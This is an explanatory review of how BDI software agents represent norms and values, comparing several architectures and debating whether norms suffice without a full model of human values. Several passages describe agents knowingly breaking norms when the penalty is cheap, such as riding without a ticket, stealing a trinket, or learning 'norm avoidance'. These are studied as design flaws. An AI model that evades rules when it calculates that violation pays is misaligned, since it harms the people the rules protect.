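# Norms and values in BDI agents: what an artificial agent needs in order to act morally

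## What is a BDI agent, and what do norms and values add to it?

A BDI agent is a computer program that chooses its actions based on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Its beliefs are its information about the world. Its desires, which programmers usually call goals, are the outcomes it has to bring about, and its intentions are the plans it has committed to. The design grew out of the philosopher Michael Bratman's work on human practical reasoning in the 1980s. Researchers have since built several programming languages around it, including AgentSpeak, Jason and JACK.

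Autonomous software increasingly acts for people or among them. For example, a care robot may order an old person's meals. Such an agent can do wrong while reaching its goal, and researchers have proposed adding norms and values to prevent this. A norm is an explicit statement of what an agent must, must not or may do in given conditions. A value is an abstract standard, such as health or fairness, by which people compare situations and actions. Researchers disagree on whether an agent needs norms, values or both to act morally, and the disagreement starts from a gap in how BDI agents reason.

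### How a BDI agent decides

De Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, in *BDI Agent Architectures*, trace the BDI design to Bratman's view that practical reasoning means weighing conflicting considerations in light of what an agent believes, desires, values and cares about. Bratman split this reasoning into deliberation, which is deciding what state of affairs to bring about, and means-ends reasoning, which is deciding how to bring it about. For means-ends reasoning, a BDI agent usually draws on a library of ready-made plans. Bordini, Hübner and colleagues (2020), in *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents*, describe the usual plan as having a trigger (the goal or event it responds to), a context condition (what the agent must believe before it can use the plan) and a body (a sequence of actions and sub-goals).

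Winikoff, Dignum and colleagues, in *Engineering norm-aware BDI agents*, use the example of an agent that has to get to work. A goal-plan tree lays out its options:

```
Goal: go to work
 |-- Plan: walk                  (if the distance is small)
 |-- Plan: use a ride-sharing service
 |-- Plan: drive                 (if the agent has a car)
 |-- Plan: use public transport
       1. go to the station
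       2. board the train
       3. wait until the destination
       4. disembark
```

The branches under a goal are alternatives, so the agent needs only one to succeed, while the branches under a plan are steps, all of which it must complete. On a morning when the office is far away and the agent has no car, the reasoning cycle runs as follows.

1. The agent takes in new information and updates its beliefs, including the beliefs about the distance and the car.
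2. It selects one event from a queue. Here the event is the new goal of going to work.
3. It finds the plans whose trigger matches the goal (all four do) and checks their context conditions. Walking and driving drop out. Ride-sharing and public transport remain applicable, and the agent selects one of them.
4. The selected plan becomes an intention, and the agent executes its next step. It then returns to the start of the cycle, so that it can take account of any change before the step after that.
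5. If a step fails, because no train comes, for example, many languages make the agent try another applicable plan for the same goal. If every alternative fails, the agent backtracks to the goal above. Suppose that going to work were itself one of two plans for a larger goal, "work": the agent could then stay at home and work there. In Jason, the programmer instead writes special plans that a failure triggers.

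In the third step, the context conditions narrow the choice to two plans but do not determine which one the agent takes. Bordini and colleagues leave the selection to a user-defined function, and the formal semantics of AgentSpeak in *On the Formal Semantics of Speech-Act Based Communication* (2011) assumes that such a function exists. According to de Silva and colleagues, the choice in many languages is arbitrary or follows the order of the plans in the program. The agent may therefore take the train only because the programmer listed that plan first. Most BDI languages also give the agent no way to deliberate about whether it should adopt a goal.

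The tree also omits buying a ticket from the four steps of its public transport plan. An agent with this tree rides without a ticket every time, and it has no belief or goal by which it could recognise that as wrong. Bratman's account of reasoning mentioned what an agent values and cares about, but the standard architecture has separate components only for beliefs, desires and intentions.

### Norms

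A norm can supply the missing ticket. BDI researchers often write norms in a five-part format that comes from the political scientists Crawford and Ostrom, in *A Grammar of Institutions*. Winikoff and colleagues apply it to the train:

| Part | What it specifies | The ticket norm |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes | who falls under the norm | a passenger of public transport |
| Deontic | must, must not or may | must |
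| Aim | the action or condition in question | have a valid ticket |
| Condition | when the norm applies | when riding public transport |
| Or else | the consequence of a violation | pay a fine |

The sanction for breaking a norm is usually a norm itself, because someone has to apply it. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two agents. Alice has three seconds to fulfil an obligation. If she fails and there is no emergency, she incurs a fine, and Bob has two seconds to apply it. If Bob fails, the sanction is his removal from the system. The chain of norms can end at a sanction that someone is able to force on the violator.

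Norms in this sense are prescriptive, meaning that they specify what agents ought to do. Descriptive norms are regularities in what agents normally do. If most passengers on a late train ride free, not paying has become a descriptive norm, but the prescriptive norm is still that they must pay. The two can influence each other, and Chopra and Singh (2018) note in *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large* that a community may turn an emergent habit into a prescription. In work on BDI agents, "norm" usually means the prescriptive kind, which a designer writes down and gives to the system.

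A system can enforce a norm through regimentation, which makes violations impossible, or through regulation, which leaves agents able to break the norm but holds them accountable if they do. A railway that wants passengers to pay uses regimentation when it installs a gate that opens only with a ticket. It uses regulation when it leaves the platform open, posts the rule and sends inspectors.

Regimentation sounds safer, and Singh, in lecture slides from 2020, accepts it as workable in a closed system. Elsewhere it has drawbacks. *Governing Governance*, a 2017 dissertation on institutional design, points out that hard constraints are not always possible to build, and that sometimes an agent ought to break the norm, as when a driver exceeds the speed limit in an emergency. Chopra and Singh add that regimentation leaves the standard of correct behaviour implicit. Singh's slides illustrate this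 with a cigarette vending machine in Valencia that short people struggle to reach, which looks like a design fault to anyone who hasn't noticed what it sells.

Even so, most of the norm-aware BDI architectures that Yan and colleagues reviewed regiment their norms. *Responsible Autonomy* (Virginia Dignum, 2017) uses the word "regulation" for what most of the field would call regimentation, which is infrastructure that makes deviation impossible.

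### Values

BDI researchers who work with values commonly start from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory. In *Understanding values*, Schwartz (2022) describes values as beliefs about desirable goals that are tied to emotion and serve as standards for judging actions, people and events. Values hold across situations, whereas norms usually concern specific actions or situations. For example, "have a ticket when you ride" is a norm, and security is a value.

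Schwartz distinguishes ten basic values and thinks they are probably universal, because they help people to meet their biological needs, to coordinate with others and to keep their groups alive. He arranges the ten in a circle, with values that tend to conflict on opposite sides:

- Self-direction and stimulation (openness to change) stand opposite security, conformity and tradition (conservation).
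- Power and achievement (self-enhancement) stand opposite universalism and benevolence (self-transcendence).
- Hedonism lies between openness to change and self-enhancement.

People differ in how they rank values by importance, and when an action serves one value at the expense of another, the trade-off between them guides the choice. Dignum argues that cultures also share values but rank them differently. In Dignum's example of a driverless car in an unavoidable accident, putting hedonism first favours protecting the passenger, while putting benevolence first can favour the pedestrians. Lower-ranked values still matter, and people pursue competing values through different acts at different times. *No Pizza for You*, by Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues, gives the example of a man who is trying to lose weight but eats cake on his birthday. He could still do a little for his health by walking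 to the shop to buy it.

An agent can achieve a goal, such as getting to work, and then drop it, but a value such as health is never finished. Preferences are more specific still and rank particular options, such as the train over the car for today's trip. Winikoff and colleagues add valuings, which are concrete good or bad features of an option, such as "slow" or "costly". Their agent compares options by these valuings, and its values can affect the comparison. An agent that values sustainability may therefore take the train where another agent with the same beliefs would drive.

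The literature does not distinguish these terms consistently. Schwartz himself explains values in terms of desirable goals, and Cranefield and colleagues treat a value both as a very abstract goal and as a metric. Chopra and Singh count speed of transportation among the values of the people involved in a transport system, while Winikoff and colleagues treat speed as a valuing.

A "value-driven" agent may or may not act morally. Schwartz's ten values include power and hedonism because his theory describes what motivates people, not what is right. A program that ranks plans by its user's values may therefore rank selfish plans highest if the user is selfish.

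### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

A program could "act morally" in several senses, which the philosopher James Moor distinguished by the part ethics plays in a machine's operation. In the weakest sense, an ethical impact agent is anything whose actions help or harm people, even a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time (Moor 2007, *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*). An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, like a cash machine that pays out the right amount or a cockpit alarm that warns pilots of the ground. An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information in a variety of situations and work out what to do, even when principles conflict. In Moor's phrase, it acts from ethics and not merely according to ethics. Full ethical agents, such as normal adult humans, also have consciousness, intentionality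 and free will. Moor recommended that research aim for explicit agents, and allowed that the line between implicit and explicit may sometimes be a matter of degree.

Dyrkolbotn, Pedersen and Slavkovik (2018), in *On the distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agency*, distinguish more sharply between implicit and explicit ethical agents. An agent fulfils an expectation implicitly if it is unable to violate that expectation, so an agent under perfect regimentation is implicit. An explicit agent judges for itself whether an action is acceptable. It may break a rule to serve the rule's purpose, as a driverless car might break a traffic rule to avoid a serious accident. They think society will need such agents because the most important norms are too vague and context-dependent to apply without reasoning. In their view, a machine that only picks the best score from a table of outcomes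 is still implicit, whatever the scores represent. This suggests that attaching value scores to an agent's plans may not be enough to make it moral.

Their test for explicit agency has two conditions. Some theory of ethical action must predict the agent's behaviour better than any other known theory, and nobody can guarantee that the agent will always choose an ethical action. They discuss a robotic floor cleaner that might push a toddler down the stairs. The second condition is hard to accept in full, because a person whom everyone can trust never to do such a thing is no less a moral agent. But it does show a tension for designers, since constraints give a guarantee that an agent exercising judgement can give only in part.

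### Three positions, and what a full model of values would contain

One position is that norms suffice. Chopra and Singh regard the norms of a sociotechnical system as its ethics for all practical purposes. Such a system includes the people and organisations involved as well as the software that acts for them. They observe that driving schools teach the ordinary norms of driving, not grand dilemmas. Broad maxims such as "do no harm" are of little use to a program, since no agent can compute all the consequences of its actions. Values still have a role in their account, because people deliberate about them when writing and revising the norms, though the values do not dictate the result. Chopra and Singh also concede that an outcome can break no norm and still violate a value. For example, a car manufacturer might listen to passengers' conversations to target advertisements when no norm forbids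 it.

Cranefield and colleagues argue that an agent must itself reason about values. A care robot that chooses a meal must balance its user's wishes, health, money and concern for the environment, and it should apply the same priorities to quite different decisions. Explicit rules for every situation would be harder to write, and harder for the user to follow, than a few underlying values. Cranefield and colleagues accept that people make many decisions by norms and long-term goals, but add that people often choose those norms and goals based on values.

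Others want both norms and values in the agent. Dignum holds that accountability requires a representation of moral values and societal norms, and that the agent should use both when it deliberates. In Dignum's hierarchy, values lead to norms, and norms lead to concrete design requirements. *Macro ethics for governing equitable sociotechnical systems* traces dilemmas to misjudged values as well as to conflicting norms, which is a reason to consider both. Some researchers have taken more than one of these positions. Michael Winikoff and Frank Dignum helped to write the case for value reasoning in *No Pizza for You*, and later designed the agent that uses both norms and valuings to decide whether to buy a train ticket.

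All three positions give human values some role, but they differ over how much of those values the agent itself must represent. The most demanding answer would be a full model of human values. Such a model would need a complete list of what people value, a value ordering for every person or group, including how priorities shift with circumstances, and a way to handle people whose orderings clash. It would also need value grounding, a rule that determines how far each concrete action or state promotes each value.

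The largest task is grounding the values, which means specifying how much each action promotes or demotes each one. In the care robot example, Cranefield and colleagues assign the numbers by hand: eating the frozen meal adds 10 to health, and eating toast subtracts 10. Those numbers cover one step of one meal for one user, and a full model would need such numbers for everything an agent might do. Schwartz's theory lists values, and psychologists can estimate how a person ranks them with questionnaires. Neither provides a rule for deciding whether buying a train ticket promotes security, conformity or universalism, or by how much.

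## How does a BDI agent take explicit norms into account?

A designer can write the ticket norm in five short parts, which is far less work than grounding a value in everything an agent might do. But the norm has no effect until it enters the agent's reasoning cycle. Since 2000, researchers have represented norms in that cycle as events that call for a plan, changes to the agent's goals and plans, entries in a schedule, and terms in a plan's score. A method from 2026 makes the norm a goal with its own plans. The designs differ in whether the agent can knowingly break a norm and in how much the programmer must specify in advance.

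### Norms as events

In *Towards socially sophisticated BDI agents* (2000), Dignum, Morley and colleagues proposed a BDI loop in which the agent decides whether to obey a norm. They rejected a simple filter on the agent's goals, because an agent with such a filter obeys every norm it can.

They also use the word "norm" more narrowly than most later authors. Suppose an organisation's employees start work at nine. If they do so only because they take their children to school first, that is just a fact about them. Starting at nine becomes a norm once people treat it as the standard, for example because it makes meetings easier to plan. Employees then also arrive at nine in the school holidays, although nobody directly punishes a latecomer. The norm becomes an obligation when the organisation attaches a penalty, such as losing an hour's pay for being late more than three times.

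Norms and obligations both depend on a preference ordering over possible situations. An obligation to bring about *p* when *q* holds, written O(*p* | *q*), means that the ordering ranks *q* with *p* above *q* without *p*, and that *p* holds in all the best situations where *q* holds. For obligations the ordering reflects punishment, and for norms it reflects benefit to the society.

When *q* becomes true, the agent posts a "deontic event" to its event queue, and this event can trigger a plan just as a new goal can. The obvious plan is to do *p*, but the programmer can write others. For example, an unscrupulous agent might leave the country to escape a burdensome obligation. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) studies a similar problem, "norm avoidance", in agents that learn by trial and error and may learn to get around their norms.

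Dignum and colleagues illustrate the loop with an agent called Al, which owes one service to its boss, Bob, and another to a co-worker, Chris. One day Al cannot provide both. A further norm requires Al to tell anyone whose request it does not intend to fulfil. This norm applies only after Al has decided not to fulfil a request, and by then Al may be unable to reach the person who made it. The modified loop therefore adds "potential" deontic events before the agent chooses, and the agent compares whole sets of plans. Al has eight sets to choose from, ranging from "help Bob and inform Chris" to "do nothing and tell nobody". Because Al ranks its obligation to its boss higher, it helps Bob and informs Chris, knowingly breaking its obligation to Chris.

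To do this, Al needs a fixed list of norms and obligations, plans for responding to them, and a ranking. Where society does not settle the ranking, the agent uses its own, which Dignum and colleagues describe as a personality. A "legalistic" agent puts obligations above norms, a "social conformist" puts norms above obligations, and a "selfish" agent puts its own goals above both. Dignum and colleagues worked through the example by hand and did not offer a complete method for resolving conflicts.

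### Adding goals and suppressing plans

Felipe Meneguzzi and Michael Luck took a more direct approach in 2009. Their agent receives a norm as a perception and, if it accepts the norm, changes its own plan library. It adds a goal and a plan to achieve that goal if the norm is an obligation, and suppresses the plans that would violate the norm if it is a prohibition. For example, a ban on boarding trains would remove the public transport plan from the agent's options while the ban was in force.

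This agent needs to know only the norms, the conditions under which each starts and stops applying, and its own plans. It needs no priorities or sanctions, because it does not compare the consequences of complying and violating. According to Winikoff and colleagues, it therefore cannot intentionally violate a norm. Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues point out in *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations* that the agent can choose to ignore a norm when it receives it. But that decision applies to the norm as a whole. Once the agent has accepted a speed limit, it in effect regiments itself, because it has no means of judging whether a particular emergency justifies breaking the limit.

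Meneguzzi, Luck and their later co-authors also found the norms too coarse, because a norm could cover only one very specific instance of a plan or every instance of it.

### Priorities and deadlines

*Programming Norm-Aware Agents* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2012) presents N-2APL, a programming language that lets an agent compare a norm with its other goals. Each obligation has a deadline and a sanction. For example, a reviewer must return a review before a conference notifies its authors, or go on a blacklist. The agent adds the obligation to its goals and gives it a priority that matches the importance of avoiding the sanction. It prioritizes prohibitions in the same way.

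The agent then builds a schedule. It considers its plans in descending order of priority and adds each one if it and all the plans already scheduled can meet their deadlines. It drops plans that do not fit and those that would violate a prohibition of higher priority than the goal they serve. Some plans can run at the same time, such as eating lunch and taking a train, while others, such as reviewing a paper, need the agent's full attention.

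Suppose the reviewer has eight hours left, a family emergency that will take four, and two reviews that will take three each. The agent schedules the emergency first because it has the highest priority. The more important review fits after it, which brings the total to seven hours. The other review no longer fits, so the agent drops it, knowingly violating the norm, and accepts the sanction.

To plan this way, the agent must know in advance how long every plan takes, what effects its actions have, and how all its goals and sanctions rank. The ranking is ordinal, so one goal of higher priority outweighs any number of lower ones. Alechina and colleagues chose this scale for computational reasons. They show that finding the best set of plans is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a fast general method for it. Their scheduling algorithm meets a weaker standard and runs in time proportional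 to the square of the number of plans. Under this standard, an agent with three equally important plans may commit to one of them even when it could have completed the other two instead. To keep the reasoning fast, they also left out prohibitions with deadlines.

The ordinal scale is a crude way to represent moral priorities. An agent that ranks a meeting just above a safety rule would break any number of safety rules of that rank to attend the meeting. Alechina and colleagues also state that their agent acts to avoid sanctions and does not see fulfilling an obligation as desirable in itself. It therefore gives trivial priority to an obligation with a trivial sanction, even when the obligation matters greatly to other people.

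### Scoring plans by compliance and violation

The ν-BDI architecture (ν stands for norms) restricts plans more finely than Meneguzzi and Luck's method. In the 2012 version, which Meneguzzi, Vasconcelos and colleagues describe in *Nu-BDI*, the agent annotates the steps of its plans with constraints. If a norm forbids evacuating people to area 3, the agent marks the evacuation step "any destination except 3" and can still use the plan for other destinations. The computation needed for annotation grows with the product of the number of plans, the number of steps in the longest plan and the number of active norms.

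At first the agent simply took the first compliant plan it found. Meneguzzi and colleagues judged this inadequate, because an agent sometimes cannot reach a goal without breaking a norm, and sometimes the reward outweighs the penalty. They therefore ranked plans by utility. The fuller version of 2015 gives the formula:

```
utility(p) = base utility of p + (f × fw) − (v × vw)
```

Here *f* is the number of norms that plan *p* fulfils and *v* is the number it violates, while *fw* and *vw* are the weights of one fulfilment and one violation. The base utility is the value of achieving the goal. The agent counts fulfilments and violations by simulating each candidate plan on a copy of its beliefs, activating or retiring norms as the simulated situation changes.

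Meneguzzi and colleagues apply this to a flood in area 1. The agent's plan is to isolate the area, evacuate the people to another area and send in emergency services from a third. One norm forbids evacuating people to an unsafe area. Another requires the emergency services to come from nearby, which here means areas 2 to 4. Isolating area 1 makes area 2 unsafe, so the prohibition on evacuating people there comes into force partway through the plan. The agent can carry out the plan in six ways. With a base utility of 0 and both weights set to 1, they score as follows:

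| Evacuate people to | Send services from | Prohibition | Obligation | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| area 2 | area 3 | violated | fulfilled | 0 |
| area 2 | area 4 | violated | fulfilled | 0 |
| area 2 | area 5 | violated | violated | −2 |
| area 3 | area 4 | respected | fulfilled | 2 |
| area 3 | area 5 | respected | violated | 0 |
| area 4 | area 5 | respected | violated | 0 |

The agent evacuates people to area 3 and sends the services from area 4. It could also knowingly break a norm. If area 2 had the only hospital, and the designer therefore gave the first option a base utility of 3, that option would score 3 and the agent would choose it despite the violation.

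These scores are the only figures Meneguzzi and colleagues give on ν-BDI's performance. They say that they tested it on a hypothetical emergency evacuation and that the amount of computation stayed within reasonable bounds, but they report no running times and leave a detailed complexity analysis to future work. The example shows that the calculation works on one small case, but not how fast ν-BDI runs with many norms or whether it makes good choices.

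The table gives some reason to doubt the choices. Moving people into an unsafe area scores 0 if the rescuers come from nearby, and so does moving them to safety if the rescuers come from one area too far away. Most people would consider the first much worse. A designer could give the prohibition a heavier weight, but the norm doesn't specify how heavy. Dignum and colleagues had already objected in 2000 that a static utility function fixes the influence of norms regardless of circumstances. Their example was a norm against deleting files, which an agent should readily break when a file contains a virus.

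ν-BDI also needs more information than the earlier designs. The programmer has to supply the conditions that start and end each norm, the preconditions and effects of every action, the base utilities and the weights. The simulation assumes that actions always succeed, so the agent may still break a norm by accident when one fails.

### Turning a norm into a goal with three plans

Winikoff and colleagues wanted a method that programmers could use with existing BDI languages. They compared seven earlier approaches, including the last three above. None could extend a plan with steps that a norm requires, such as buying a ticket before a train journey, and only one worked with an off-the-shelf BDI platform. Their own method has four steps.

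1. **Translate the norm into a goal.** The new goal has three plans: violate the norm, comply with it, or do nothing because it does not apply. The norm's "attributes" part, which specifies who falls under it, becomes the context condition of the plans. For a "must" norm, the compliance plan contains the required action. For a "must not" norm, the violation plan contains the forbidden action.
2. **Link the goal to the agent's tree.** The programmer looks for the point where the norm's condition applies and where the agent can still comply. If passengers can buy tickets online at any time, the link can start from the public transport plan as a whole. If only the station sells them, it must start from a particular step. For a forbidden action, such as phoning on the train, the programmer replaces every occurrence of the action with a link to the norm's goal.
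3. **Label the plans with valuings.** These features of an option, such as its cost, come from earlier work on value-based planning. The violation plan gets the consequences in the norm's "or else" part, and the compliance plan gets the cost of any extra steps.
4. **Choose by preferences while running.** The programmer defines which valuings the agent prefers to which others. An option is best if the agent prefers no other applicable option to it. The preferences need not be numerical or rank every pair of options, but they must not run in a circle. If several options are best, the language's normal selection picks one.

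For the ticket norm, the first three steps produce this tree:

```
Goal: ticket norm   (linked from the plan "use public transport")
 |-- Plan: do nothing and violate   (if a passenger)
 |       [expected fine, reputation loss]
 |-- Plan: buy a ticket             (if a passenger)
 |       [ticket cost, public good]
 |-- Plan: do nothing               (if not a passenger)
```

The agent also passes valuings back along the link. When it compares ways of getting to work, it includes the cost of a ticket or a fine in its valuing of public transport, so it can take the norm into account before choosing the train.

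### Comply, violate or change plan

In the example, ride-sharing costs 3, driving costs 2 and a train ticket costs 1. The expected fine, estimated from the size of the fine and the chance of getting caught, is 1.5. The agent prefers faster options, and between equally fast options it prefers the cheaper one. If it values sustainability, it treats a sustainable option as one step faster, which puts the train level with the car. The agent also multiplies spending on the public good, such as a train ticket, by a factor called *av*, which is below 1 if it values such spending and 1 or more if it does not.

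An agent that does not value sustainability drives if it has a car and otherwise uses ride-sharing, so the ticket norm never comes up. For agents that do value it, Winikoff and colleagues give three main cases:

| Agent | Ticket counts as | Expected fine | Driving | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *av* = 0.5, no car | 0.5 | 1.5 | not possible | buys a ticket and takes the train |
| *av* = 2, no car | 2 | 1.5 | not possible | takes the train without a ticket |
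| *av* = 1, car with low running costs | 1 | 1.5 | less than 1 | drives |

In the first case, the agent interrupts its journey plan before going to the station, buys the ticket and then resumes the plan. In the second, it compares the ticket price with the fine and knowingly violates the norm. In the third, the norm leads the agent to choose another means of transport. Without the norm, the train would seem free and the agent would take it.

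With these prices, the agent complies when *av* is below 1.5 and violates the norm when it is above. An agent that is indifferent to the public good has an *av* of 1 and buys a ticket, because the ticket costs less than the expected fine. The agent in the example violates the norm because it counts the ticket at twice its price. If a lower fine or fewer inspectors brought the expected fine below 1, the indifferent agent would also ride without a ticket.

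The method makes norms easy to modify. Exempting children under five, or people of 65 and over outside peak hours, only requires redefining "passenger". A norm for holders of concession cards needs a goal with four plans, because they can violate it either by buying no ticket or by buying a reduced one without carrying the card.

Winikoff and colleagues also add a norm that limits working from home to three days a week. An agent that has used up its three days sets out for the office. If the journey fails and the agent is running late for a meeting, it works from home because its preferences rank punctuality above the norm.

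The evaluation consists of this example and its variations. Winikoff and colleagues implemented it in Jason, but they have not yet built a larger system or measured how much the extra reasoning slows an agent. Their agent also cannot take on new norms while it is running.

### Prohibitions on states

The method is hard to apply to norms that forbid a state of affairs. If a norm forbids phoning on the train, the programmer can find the phone call in the agent's plans and replace it with a link. But for a norm against being on the train without a ticket, there may be no single action to replace. The agent would have to work out whether a course of action leads to the forbidden state before choosing it. Standard BDI platforms do not provide this look-ahead.

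To prevent a forbidden state, Winikoff and colleagues suggest forbidding the action that leads to it, so, for example, an agent without a ticket must not board the train. They say this often works but acknowledge that it is not theoretically the same as forbidding the state. A passenger who boards with a valid ticket and then loses it is in the forbidden state without having done the forbidden action. Meneguzzi and colleagues give an example where only the action matters. A person under the influence of opiates has broken the law if they took heroin, but not if they took morphine on prescription.

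N-2APL and ν-BDI can handle prohibitions on states because their programmers list the effects of every action. An N-2APL agent checks whether a plan's effects include the forbidden state, while a ν-BDI agent simulates the plan. Winikoff and colleagues consider adding look-ahead planning or summaries of actions' effects to their own method. Either addition would require the programmer to supply more information, which the method otherwise largely avoids.

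### Preferences that the norm does not supply

The agent that buys a ticket and the agent that rides without one have the same norm, the same beliefs about the journey and the same expected fine. They differ only in *av*. The norm specifies who must have a ticket, when, and what happens if they don't, but it does not specify *av*. A railway can make compliance more attractive by raising the fine, but the agent still needs a way to compare money with speed and the public good.

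The other designs that let an agent knowingly violate a norm also need preferences to decide whether it complies. Dignum and colleagues supply these through a personality, Alechina and colleagues through a priority ordering, and Meneguzzi and colleagues through weights and base utilities. Meneguzzi and Luck's 2009 agent needs no such preferences once it has accepted a norm, but only because it can then no longer choose whether to comply.

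The missing preferences also affect whether a knowing violation is morally acceptable. A driver who speeds to a hospital and a passenger who dodges a fare both understand the rule and accept the penalty. In the ticket example, the valuings attached to violation are a fine and a loss of reputation, both of which affect the agent itself. The preference rules compare only speed, sustainability and cost, so even the loss of reputation does not affect the choice. Harm to others would count only if the programmer added it as a valuing and gave the agent a preference about it.

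Winikoff and colleagues expect that software could generate most of the code for a norm-aware agent directly from its goal-plan tree, but not the preferences, which depend on the domain and possibly on the individual agent. In the ticket example, the preferences consist of two rules, a setting for sustainability and one number for the public good. These are enough to determine whether the agent pays, though they are far less than a full model of human values.

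## Why might norms be enough without a full model of human values?

The agent in the ticket example needs only a handful of preferences to decide whether to pay. Some researchers think that an agent can manage with about as little knowledge of values, provided that people have written good norms for it. Their case comes down to four premises:

1. Nobody can give an agent a full model of human values. People dispute what is valuable, and no agent could compute with a complete account even if they agreed.
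2. Norms are easier to work with, because they are public, they apply to a particular role or place, and others can check whether an agent has complied.
3. People behave acceptably in their roles by following such norms, without a complete ethics.
4. An artificial agent in a similar role can do the same.

The modest conclusion is that an agent can behave acceptably without a full model of human values. An agent that merely complies with norms acts, in Moor's phrase, according to ethics and not from ethics. It may still know something about values, but on this argument its knowledge need not be complete. Even this modest result may be very useful for safety, because if agents reliably avoid doing what they must not do, people stay in charge and can go on working out what they value.

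### The trouble with complete values

Chopra and Singh point out that centuries of moral philosophy have produced no universal answer about ethical judgements. Utilitarian, egalitarian and libertarian principles are all useful but incompatible, so a designer who builds one of them into an agent favours it over the others.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, develop the point in detail. They criticise the common view that human values are preferences and that an AI system should satisfy as many of them as possible. On this view, a system that serves *n* people maximises a weighted sum:

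```
U(x) = w1·U1(x) + w2·U2(x) + ... + wn·Un(x)
```

Here *U1(x)* is the utility of outcome *x* for the first person, and *w1* is the weight given to that person's utility. The economist John Harsanyi proved that a system must use a sum of this kind if it and all the people meet the standard axioms of rational choice and it follows any preference that everyone shares.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that people meet those axioms. A person may be unable to compare two options, in which case no single number represents how much they prefer each. Comparing utilities between people also requires a moral justification beyond the mathematics. Even if utilities could represent and compare everyone's preferences, a system would have to infer the preferences of everyone alive and plan for them under uncertainty, which is computationally intractable. They add that no company with a realistic chance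 of building such an impartial planner has an incentive to do so.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that stakeholders negotiate standards for each role that an AI system plays. For example, self-driving cars should follow the rules of the road, and assistants should avoid harmful language. A system then has to learn only a limited set of constraints, and people who would never agree on one ranking of all outcomes may still agree on these. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think developers already work this way, though they don't describe it in these terms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of training language models, people compare pairs of answers. They are judging how well each answer meets a standard such as helpfulness or truthfulness, although developers usually call the results preferences. *Positive Alignment* (2026) finds a wider shift in the field from individual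 preferences towards negotiated standards and social roles.

These objections count most against a system that tries to optimise everyone's preferences at once, and much less against a care robot that uses a few numbers to represent one user's health and money. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept numerical rewards for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people know how to weigh quality against cost. They also expect a good assistant to understand and respect the values of the person it helps. Their argument therefore supports giving up on a full model of human values, but not building an agent that knows nothing about values.

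Norms also have to settle some questions that values leave open. An agent with a full model of human values would still not know which side of the road to drive on, because people care about driving safely and not about which side they use. Demski argues more generally in *Learning Normativity* that norms result from complex negotiation, so they need not match what anyone would get by maximising a set of values.

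### Norms as the ethics of a system

Chopra and Singh move the moral question from the agent to the sociotechnical system around it. In their example of driverless transport, the stakeholders include owners, passengers, the public, manufacturers, garages, insurers and regulators. These people deliberate about their values and write norms such as the following:

| Value | Norm |
|---|---|
| Well-being | The manufacturer must apply all mandated software updates. |
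| Safety | The owner must not operate the car unless it is certified roadworthy. |
| Safety | The manufacturer must install a device that safely disables a car driven for more than an hour without certification. The owner may override it by declaring an emergency. |
| Privacy | The manufacturer may record operational information, but must not share it with third parties without consent. |

A software agent can comply with norms without representing the values behind them. The stakeholders are responsible for considering those values through governance, which has three parts. In design, they ask whether the norms satisfy everyone's values and whether they have left anyone out. In enactment, they check whether the participants behaved as expected. In adaptation, they revise the norms in response to the outcomes and any change in their values.

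Chopra and Singh rely on regulation, so an agent that breaks a norm has to account for it, and they insist that this involves more than a penalty. Suppose a nurse must not give a patient a controlled drug without a prescription, and would lose a bonus for doing so. If the nurse treats the lost bonus as the only consequence of breaking the norm, the norm becomes "don't do it, or pay", and a nurse who has paid owes nobody an explanation. The train agent of Winikoff and colleagues treats its fine this way. Now suppose the patient is dying and the nurse gives the drug. The nurse may go unpunished, or even be praised, but still has to account for the decision.

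Human societies seem to offer some support for this approach. Hadfield (2025), in *Alignment is social*, argues that societies are organised around shared judgements and cooperative norms, and that AI systems should align with these instead of with values that developers extract from people and build in. Chopra and Singh make the same point on a small scale with their comparison to driving schools. But the pupils at a driving school have had years of moral upbringing, so the instructor doesn't need to tell them to stop for a child who has fallen in the road, or explain why. An artificial agent starts without that background, so we need separate evidence that norms would be enough for artificial agents in such roles.

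### What a reward function leaves out

An agent might learn moral behaviour by observing people, in which case nobody would have to write down norms for it. Stuart Russell and other AI researchers have suggested inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) for this. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a reward function, which assigns a number to each step it takes. In IRL, an agent observes someone's behaviour and infers a reward function that would explain it.

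Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, argue that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers a reward function from behaviour, is not enough on its own for an agent to act morally. People judge an action partly by the intentions and reasons behind it, the norms that apply, and what the agent would have done in other circumstances. An observer cannot easily infer these from behaviour. For example, one helper may call a nurse for a person in pain while another holds the person's hand, though both are following the same norm. A robot in a queue may have to explain what it is queuing for or how queues work, and an inferred reward function contains neither answer. It also contains no rule that someone could find and correct after a mistake.

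Arnold and colleagues also describe an agent in a shop. A trinket costs $30 and is worth $60 to the agent, and the penalty for being caught shoplifting is 100. Buying the trinket gains the agent about 30. Stealing it gains 60 minus the expected penalty, which is more than buying gains whenever the chance of getting caught is below about 30%. In that case a reinforcement learner will steal, and so will an agent that learns from it through IRL. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that the same problem affects other ways of learning morality by observation. It therefore counts equally against inferring norms from what people do.

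Their argument about timing applies more specifically to rewards. It uses an abstract example with three states, which amounts to this:

```
A <--> B <--> C
```

One norm requires an agent that has been in A to go to B and then on to C. Another requires an agent that has been in C to go to B and then not back to C. The agent must therefore move back and forth between A and C, and its correct move in B depends on where it came from. A standard reward function depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. For any such function, there is a best policy that always takes the same action in a given state. In B, that policy always turns towards A or always towards C, so it violates one of the norms. A logic with operators for time, such as "next" and "until", can express both norms directly.

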